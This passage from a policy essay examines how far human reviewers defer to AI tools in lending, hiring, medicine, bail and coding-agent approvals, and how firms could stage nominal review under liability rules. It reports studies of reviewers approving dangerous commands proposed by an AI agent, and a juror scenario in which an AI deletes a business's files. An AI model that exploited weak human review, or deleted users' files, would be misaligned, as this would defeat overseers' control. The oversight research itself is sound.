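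Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over records, but not records that it never made. If a lender's officers never wrote down an opinion before seeing the model's score, and the lender never hid a score from them, it can't supply that evidence after an applicant sues. A law that depended on the stronger measures would have to require deployers to collect the data from the start.

Ordinary logs can sometimes be a partial substitute. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that use the cut-offs in a tool's scores. The lender's tool marks anyone below 50 as a likely default, but applicants who score 49 and 51 are otherwise almost the same. If officers refuse 90% of applicants who score 49 and only 20% of those who score 51, the mark probably accounts for most of the 70-point difference. A court could order this analysis years later using only a list of scores and decisions.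 It would show how strongly officers relied on the mark for borderline applicants, but not for someone who scored 38.

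## How much do human reviewers defer in practice?

Researchers have tested bankers, recruiters, doctors, judges and programmers in several of these ways, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, paid testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands that an AI agent seemed to be proposing. In another, bankers and recruiters barely followed an AI's advice, although most of them would have earned more if they had.

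### Bankers and recruiters

The second experiment is the closest to the lender's case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

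About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs about equally, and neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI changed who they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men.

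So a tool can pass on its bias even when reviewers know about the bias and follow the tool only a little. A rule with a high threshold for reliance would probably give the developer of such a tool no extra duties, even though women would still lose loans and jobs because of the tool.

In a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. A reviewer has little reason of her own to choose between equal candidates, so a slight tendency to follow the AI may determine whom she picks.

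### Doctors given wrong answers

Doctors have more expertise to judge a model's advice with. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which were correct for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

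Doctors given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given wrong recommendations in half the cases averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the difference on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. But the trial didn't compare wrong advice with no advice, so some of the gap comes from the second group missing out on helpful advice rather than abandoning correct diagnoses because of the AI's errors.

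In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with its cited sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. After seeing the model's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

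In the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times. Physicians kept it in only eight of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. These are small numbers, and physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it. Still, the results are a problem for the FDA's exemption, which assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation are less likely to depend on it. Here, the citations that appeared to support the wrong answer may have persuaded physicians to accept it.

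An older experiment found much heavier deference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced 45.5%.

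Those figures don't transfer easily to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the AI was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A more accurate tool gives reviewers fewer errors to accept. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

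The harm a tool causes depends on its error rate as well as on how often reviewers defer to it. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers accept every error, it causes at most 2% of decisions to be wrong. If it is wrong in 30% of cases and reviewers accept only a quarter of the errors, it could cause up to 7.5% of decisions to be wrong.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask its user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users defer to the agent, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, so the same people can be much more critical of a different kind of output.

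Anthropic also tested for errors directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review, since it was explaining its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But even if ordinary users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

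Some users don't review individual actions at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with coding agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had gone through on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make a real decision. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside the script. (Incident reports can't show how often review succeeds, because nobody files a report when it does.)

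Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be monitoring it. Blockchain News, summarising an earlier Anthropic study of agent autonomy, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose above 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which a court would miss if it looked only at approvals.

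### Call workers and judges who resisted

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the child. The tool labeled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. The county later discovered that a software glitch had produced some incorrect scores.

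De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the glitch to test whether staff noticed wrong scores. Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

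Staff investigated 57% of the mislabelled calls, but this probably overstates how often they deferred to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after it arrived, so they would probably have investigated many of these anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did so well because they heard the calls, could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the tool existed. Like them, the loan officer has better information than the tool, from the bank letter, but she has only ninety seconds to use it. It is unclear whether staff who join after a tool arrives will ever learn to work without it.

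Judges seem to resist too. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and concludes that the scores had modest effects at most, with no evidence of over-reliance. It also cites a study in which the recommendations' influence declined over time, the opposite of what happened with Anthropic's testers.

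*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a much larger effect in Kentucky, where judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

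These findings are compatible because a judge can overrule a tool often and still follow it when she is undecided. The Kentucky result also supports treating a screen that fills in a refusal differently from one that only displays a score.

### What makes people defer

Knowing the subject helps. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, though they still accepted many. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Training in AI may help less. The trial in Pakistan had no untrained doctors for comparison, but it shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to stop doctors from accepting wrong suggestions.

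People defer more under heavy workloads and time pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were hurried or had complex tasks relied too much on automated advice. People also defer more when an output is hard to check. Repetition alone may be enough to increase deference, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as the requests accumulated.

There is less evidence about whether reviewers should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a recent randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion first or formed their own first. But that result concerns accuracy, and two groups can be equally accurate even if one accepts more of the AI's mistakes, as long as it also accepts more of the AI's good advice.

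People follow a system more if they have seen it do well, and less if they have seen it repeat the same mistake. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds. Loan officers have an additional difficulty, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback.

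Reviewers also think about blame. Albright explains the Kentucky result this way. A judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime, while a judge who departs from it takes the blame alone. A loan officer is in a similar position. If she approves an applicant who scored 38 and he defaults, her manager will ask why, but probably nobody will question a refusal.

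However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. The effect presumably depends on which decisions they have to justify. Having to justify every decision gives an officer a reason to read the file, but she has a reason to defer if she must justify only her overrides. A reliance rule could therefore increase reliance if it let officers or their managers pass the blame for a refusal to the developer.

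### When deferring is right

Not all of this deference is a failure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who overruled an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most were no better than random at choosing which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

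The successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm didn't have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges in aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

Doctors can also be too reluctant to defer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained almost nothing from a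 model that was better at the task. Models have improved greatly since then, so the case for deferring to them on such questions is probably stronger now.

But whether reviewers should defer depends on the tool. In Dane County, the judge was right to resist the tool's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following them automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

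It also depends on what the decision is for. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, even when it favoured men and following it meant discriminating.

If most reviewers make results worse when they overrule a good tool, a deployer may reasonably tell them to overrule it only when they have specific evidence, such as a bank letter. But reviewers will then catch few of the errors that leave no such evidence in the file. The developer has to find those errors itself, because the deployer has good reason not to ask its reviewers to look for them.

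### One tool, many degrees of reliance

Suppose a law gave a developer extra duties once reviewers accepted 90% of its tool's serious errors. Anthropic's testers accepted about 83% early in a session and about 95% after 50 requests, so the same tool would cross the threshold during a long session. Overall, they accepted about 86%, so a regulator who used the average would conclude that the duties didn't apply, even though reviewers had almost stopped catching serious errors in long sessions.

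Reliance also varies between people and tasks. At one hospital, a senior radiologist might reject nearly half of a tool's wrong suggestions while a trainee rejects a fifth. A programmer may approve nearly all of a tool's commands but reject two in five of its plans. No single figure can therefore describe how heavily deployers rely on a tool, and a developer with a thousand customers could not calculate one for each reviewer and time of day.

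A developer can still foresee that people will pay less attention to the fiftieth request than to the fifth, and that a trainee will accept more mistakes than a specialist. A duty based on foreseeable reliance could require it to test its tool with the kinds of reviewer and the workloads it should expect, including the worst. In a claim for compensation, a court would need evidence of how the officer used the score when she refused the applicant, because her average reliance on it over the year might be badly misleading.

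## Would a reliance rule lead firms to stage human review?

Human review can become nominal without anyone intending it, as happened with Anthropic's testers. Under a reliance rule, the developer and the deployer might also save money by letting that happen, or by setting up the review that way from the start.

### The price of a signature

Suppose a law gives the developer of the scoring tool extra duties, such as independent testing and yearly reports, once lenders rely heavily on its scores. The incentive would then work as follows:

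1. The developer avoids the cost of those duties if the lender can show that its officers make the decisions.
2. The lender has to pay the officers, so it wants their part to be cheap.
3. The cheapest arrangement that still looks like a human decision is a signature that takes a few seconds.
4. The developer can charge less to a lender that promises to have its officers sign, so both companies gain.

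The developer may sincerely require lenders to use human judgment, much as SCHUFA's contracts forbid banks to rely exclusively on its scores, and the lender may sincerely agree. But if neither company checks what officers do with three hundred files a day, the promise can become false without anyone planning a deception.

These figures are illustrative. The extra duties would cost the developer $150,000 a year. Real review, with enough time to read each file, would cost the lender $200,000. Nominal review would cost $10,000 plus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

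| Combined yearly cost | No penalty | Expected penalty of $100,000 | Expected penalty of $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | $10,000 | $110,000 | $170,000 |
| Accepting the duties | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Real review | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

With no penalty, nominal review saves the two companies a combined $140,000 a year. If the developer cuts its price by $80,000, each company is $70,000 better off after the lender pays for the signatures.

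Nominal review remains the cheapest option until the expected penalty exceeds $140,000. If a regulator catches one offender in twenty each year, the fine would have to be more than $2.8 million. Above that, the companies would accept the duties. This is a reasonable result because the developer would then test its tool properly, but the officer still wouldn't have time to read the bank letter. No penalty on nominal review would make real review the cheapest option unless the cost of real review fell below $150,000.

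Real review may recover some of its cost. If careful officers saved the lender $60,000 a year in bad loans and lost customers, the net cost would be $140,000. The companies would then choose real review once the expected penalty passed $130,000.

A legislature might make the duties heavier to encourage real review, but without better enforcement this would make nominal review more tempting. If the duties cost $250,000, real review at $200,000 would be cheaper than accepting them. Nominal review, however, would save $240,000 instead of $140,000, and it would remain the cheapest option until the expected penalty exceeded $190,000.

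The incentive to stage review also depends on how many customers the developer has. If the duties apply once to the whole tool, a developer with twenty lenders would do better to accept them, because twenty sets of signatures cost $200,000. If the duties apply separately for each customer, the calculation is the same as for one lender. A gradual rule would remove the sudden jump in costs but not the incentive to stage review. If the duties cost $1,500 for each percentage point of reliance, a signature that makes reliance look like 60% instead of 100% would still save $60,000.

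### An expert who may or may not check

The economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model a similar choice in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth V to the expert, but with probability q it does harm H to somebody else, and H is larger than V. If the harm occurs, the expert also loses d in reputation.

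An AI system recommends one of the options. With probability p its information is sound and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates and is correct half the time by luck, so overall it is right with probability (1 + p)/2. The developer can spend money to raise p, but customers can't see whether it has. The expert can pay k to check a recommendation, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m.

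The results depend on who has to pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate them with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2.

If the expert is liable, he checks exactly when checking is socially worthwhile. With these values, he ignores an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. He checks the favourable recommendations of one that is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and above 95% he follows the AI without checking. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

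If the developer is liable, it does invest. But with the same values, an expert who has the AI acts on every favourable recommendation without checking, however poor the AI is. (An expert with more reputation at stake may check too much instead. He may even refuse to use the AI, because he knows he wouldn't bother to check it.)

Making the expert liable can therefore produce the better overall result only if it leads to worthwhile checking. With these values and the paper's assumed cost of improving accuracy, the checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is right about 83% of the time before the developer invests anything. Above that level, it is better to make the developer liable and give up the checking, even though a liable expert would still check. So a rule that produced no real review wouldn't necessarily be bad if the developer was liable for the AI's errors and the AI was already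 accurate.

The model also includes something close to staged review. Under a third rule, the expert is liable unless he checks, in which case the developer is liable. Suppose a court can establish that he checked but not what he found. An expert who cares little about his reputation may then check, discover a hallucination and follow the recommendation anyway, because checking has moved the liability to the developer. With the values above, he would do this with any AI that is right less than about 98% of the time.

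A reliance rule would do the opposite of this third rule by making the developer responsible when the expert did *not* check. De Chiara and colleagues don't analyse that case, but their reasoning suggests that the expert would have even less reason to check than if the developer were always liable, since checking would make him liable. It also suggests that the developer would want him to check and would have to pay him to do it.

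Everything would then depend on the contract between them, which the model mostly leaves out. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that such contracts would work well, because checking is hard to verify and because the law often forbids companies to limit their product liability by contract. The first problem matters most here, because a developer that can't tell real checking from a signature will pay for the signature whether or not anyone has checked.

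The model is also limited because it assumes that the developer has no competitors and that both parties can afford to pay for the harm. It further assumes that checking costs the expert k whether or not he uses the result, so staging a review is no cheaper than doing a real one.

Two of its results still bear on how to design a rule. First, better checking can make the AI worse, because it gives a liable developer less reason to invest in accuracy. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, an improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would without checks. Second, if customers could see how accurate the AI was, holding only the expert liable would lead to both the right amount of checking and the right investment. A large bank that can test a scoring tool on its old loans may be close to that position, but a small lender probably isn't.

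### New York's hiring law

The best evidence about how firms respond to a reliance threshold comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify job applicants. The duties fall on the employer, not the developer, so this isn't a full reliance rule, but the employer faces the same choice about how to describe its decisions.

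Under the city's definition, a tool is covered if the employer does any of three things with its score or ranking:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgment.

The second test produces odd results. The law covers an employer that gives the score 34% of the weight and two other criteria 33% each, but not one that gives the score 45% and an interview 55%, even though the second employer gives the score more weight. The stated weights may also not reflect how much the score affects the decision. If interviewers give nearly everyone seven out of ten, the score will determine who gets the job even though it officially counts for less than the interview.

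In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students pose as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have sent its notices by email or put its audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

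Some of their findings do suggest that employers used the definition to avoid the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some assured applicants that they didn't rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to escape the second or third test. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

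Another plausible motive, unrelated to reliance, is to avoid a discrimination lawsuit, which an employer may invite by publishing evidence of bias. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, all but nine of the 386 comparisons between groups were above 0.8. American regulators usually suspect discrimination below that level. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

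In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

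This is better evidence about the expected penalty than about anyone's motive. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. If the agency catches about one offender in seventeen, the expected penalty is roughly $32,000, even if it always charges the maximum. That is far below the $140,000 needed in the illustration. The estimate also assumes that the agency looks at every employer, but in practice it has mostly waited for complaints.

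With so little risk, an employer hardly needs to stage human review. Law360 quotes the lawyer Reid Skibell as saying that employers can in effect opt out "by deciding that the law doesn't apply to you". Staging a review takes at least a signature, which is more work than saying nothing. Stronger enforcement might therefore produce more staged review at first, as employers that had ignored the law looked for a way to argue that it didn't cover them.

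None of these studies observed recruiters at work, so they can't show how many employers had added a person who merely approved the tool's choices, or rule out that some employers had really reduced their reliance. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

### Can human review make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green objects more generally to laws that depend on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed tools without fixing them. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong,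 that official is also convenient to blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

Green was writing about rules that require oversight, which a reliance rule does not, but in one respect his argument applies more strongly to a reliance rule. A nominal reviewer gives false reassurance under either kind of rule, but under a reliance rule, having one can also release the developer from the duty to test. An oversight requirement leaves the developer's own duties unchanged. Under a reliance rule, the tool that counts repaid loans as unpaid would then get less scrutiny because an officer signs each refusal.

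The best reply is that a reliance rule also gives developers a reason to make their tools easier to check. The officer now sees only a score of 38. If she saw "38, mainly because of one unpaid loan", she could check that reason against the bank letter in seconds. Suppose this feature costs the developer $20,000 a year and reduces the cost of real review from $200,000 to $110,000. Real review would then cost the two companies $130,000 in total, less than the $150,000 cost of the duties.

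Nominal review would still be cheaper unless the expected penalty exceeded $120,000, so the reply works only if regulators can detect and punish nominal review. But a large enough penalty can now make real review the cheapest choice, which no penalty could have done with the original figures. The explanation also has to help officers find errors, which the citations in the dermatology experiment didn't reliably do.

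Wright and colleagues make a similar concession about Local Law 144. They would prefer a law that covered tools based on their purpose, regardless of how heavily employers said they relied on them, but they accept that the existing exemption may encourage employers to rely on such tools less. Whether employers mostly reduce their reliance or merely claim to depends largely on which costs less, and in New York the claim has cost them almost nothing.

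### Jurors near a threshold

A sharp threshold could also affect the people who decide cases. A juror who knows that a company escapes liability below a certain level of reliance might adjust her view of the facts to reach the outcome she prefers.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with thresholds for fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that offered the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally bear fault, and divided the fault again. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change their answers once more.

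About two-thirds of them learned a rule with a sharp threshold. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. If the victim lost $100,000, reducing his share of the fault from 50% to 49% raises his compensation from nothing to $51,000.

Few participants took advantage of this. Those who learned a rule with a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, nine times in the victim's favour. Those who learned rules without a threshold crossed the same lines in 3 of 131 judgments. Across all the rules, knowing about a threshold made participants 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a result on the victim's side of it (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

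The few participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the level at which the company could have to pay the user's share too. This participant justified the change by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which the case description didn't say.

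The study was about fault, not reliance, and its participants had nothing to gain from either answer. A developer that could save $150,000 has a much stronger reason to stay below a reliance threshold. Such a threshold may therefore distort companies' behavior more than it distorts jury findings.

The study's other main result is less reassuring. About 36% of participants blamed the AI itself in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of 97 judgments. Many of these participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase. One participant first gave the company 40% of the fault, the user 35%, the victim 10% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to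 45% and the victim's to 25%.

If real juries behave the same way, a developer has a further reason to want a person to sign off on every decision. The signature may keep reliance below the threshold, and if a case reaches court anyway, jurors can blame the person who signed. The study didn't test this directly, because all of its cases included a human user. It also didn't ask participants to divide fault between a model's developer and a separate company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues expect those companies to settle that division by contract.

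Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly, so that a victim wouldn't lose out when jurors put most of the blame on a user with no money. Their proposal wouldn't help when jurors move the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

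## How could a rule tell real review from nominal review?

A law that penalises nominal review has to define real review, and Colorado, California, the UK and the EU have each tried to do so. To test their definitions, suppose the lender now gives its officer 400 files a day instead of 300. She has about 67 seconds for each file in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

### Four definitions

Colorado's Act defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone with authority to approve, change or override the decision. Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed, the reviewer must also:

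- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

California's shorter definition requires the reviewer to understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the first requirement as a duty to train reviewers. An earlier, stricter draft from California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2024), also covered any score that a reviewer used as "a primary factor". That draft would have covered a tool if an officer relied heavily on its score, even if she had studied every page of the file. The final rules don't cover the tool if she studies the file carefully, even if she then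 follows the score nearly every time.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act says little about what that means, except that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. The data-protection regulator's earlier guidance on AI is more helpful. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's output, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to overrule it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

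Guidance on the GDPR, which the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, says companies can't escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In California, the UK and the EU, real review can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so a company has a reason to fake it. Colorado's definition instead applies to a review that a refused applicant can request. As the law firm ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) points out, Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews, though a lender could still argue that its officer's independent judgment meant the tool did not materially influence the decision.

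### The officer with 400 files

| Element | Where it appears | Does the officer meet it? | Can ordinary records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | All four | Formally, yes | Partly |
| Training or competence | All four | Probably | Mostly |
| Looking at other evidence | All four | Not in most files | They can disprove it |
| Information about how the tool reached its output | Colorado | No, she sees only a score | Yes |
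| Not following the output by default | Colorado, and in effect the UK and EU guidance | Probably not | No |

The reviewer's software lets her approve an applicant who scored 38, so she has formal authority. The records won't show that her manager questions every approval of a low score but never questions a refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules tried to address this by barring senior managers from steering a reviewer's decision and requiring the company to protect her from retaliation. An investigator could look for steering in her targets and appraisals, but might learn more by interviewing former officers.

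Training is easy to document and doesn't prove much. The doctors in the Pakistan trial were trained too, and still followed wrong advice.

She most clearly fails the requirement to look at other evidence, and timestamps alone would show it, since nobody can read a whole file in 67 seconds.

The draft would have required companies to keep a record of each review, including who did it, the times, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written reason for the result. But a reviewer can have evidence available without reading it. *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules from Contestability, therefore recommends recording what reviewers actually considered. Those records would be better, though the reviewer or her employer would still write them.

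Written reasons used to be reasonable evidence of a reviewer's effort, because writing 400 of them took work. A language model can now produce 400 plausible, specific explanations in minutes. Colorado's draft barred automated tools from assisting in the review, but an investigator reading a fluent paragraph about an applicant's income can't easily tell whether the reviewer or a model wrote it.

No lender could give every file real attention at this volume, because 400 files at twenty minutes each would need about 18 officers. Colorado's approach takes far less staff time. If the officer refuses 120 people a day and one in ten asks for a review, a second person can spend twenty minutes on each of those 12 files in four hours. But the other 108 get only the officer's 67 seconds, and some of them won't have asked for a review because they don't know that the tool made a mistake.

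Even the second review may be superficial. The Act requires it only where "commercially reasonable", while the 2024 act, according to ZwillGen, required it wherever it was technically feasible. In one of the August draft's examples, a customer applies for a store card at the till and the tool rejects her application. The reviewer checks that the tool worked, sees that her credit score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal without checking anything else. That might be enough for a store card. It wouldn't help the man the lender refused, whose score was also below the cut-off, unless the reviewer noticed that the tool had malfunctioned. In that case the draft called for the lender to correct the tool and decide again or, if it couldn't correct the tool, to look at his evidence afresh.

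### Quotas of overrides

The most important element is that the reviewer doesn't follow the output by default, but ordinary records can't establish this. A regulator may be tempted to use the override rate instead. The August draft came close to this by treating a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review.

A lender could satisfy such a test with a quota. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of the 400 files, and the lender tells its officer to override 12 a day. If she picks them at random, she will on average correct 0.6 of the 20 errors and reverse 11.4 correct decisions. Her override rate of 3% would look plausible for a tool with a 5% error rate. To limit its losses, the lender could have her override only rejections of applicants who scored 48 or 49, where a wrong approval costs little, and never those of applicants who scored 38.

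So a legal minimum for overrides or review times could be worse than no rule. A lender can meet a minimum review time by keeping files open on a second screen.

### First opinions and planted errors

A requirement that the officer record her decision before she sees the score is much harder to fake, because it produces evidence about her own view. But the lender could still cheat by letting the score leak. If the system sorts the day's files from highest score to lowest, an officer at the bottom of the queue knows what the tool recommends without seeing a number. She can then enter "refuse" to match the tool, and the log will record her decision as independent. The rule would have to require that files appear in random order and that the system log when anything derived from the score first appears on her screen.

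Honest first opinions on all 400 files would take more than 33 hours at five minutes each. The lender could instead ask for them on a random tenth of the files, which would take three hours and twenty minutes. But unless it also hired someone, the officer would have only 42 seconds for each of the other 360.

Planted errors expose an officer who meets a quota by overriding files at random. If she overrides 3% of files this way, she will reject about 3% of the planted errors, however healthy her override rate looks. Planted errors also interrupt her less, since she treats them as ordinary files. If one file in a hundred contains a planted error, ten officers will see 320 of them in eight working days, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate of the share they catch. Inventing those errors would take 160 hours at half an hour each.

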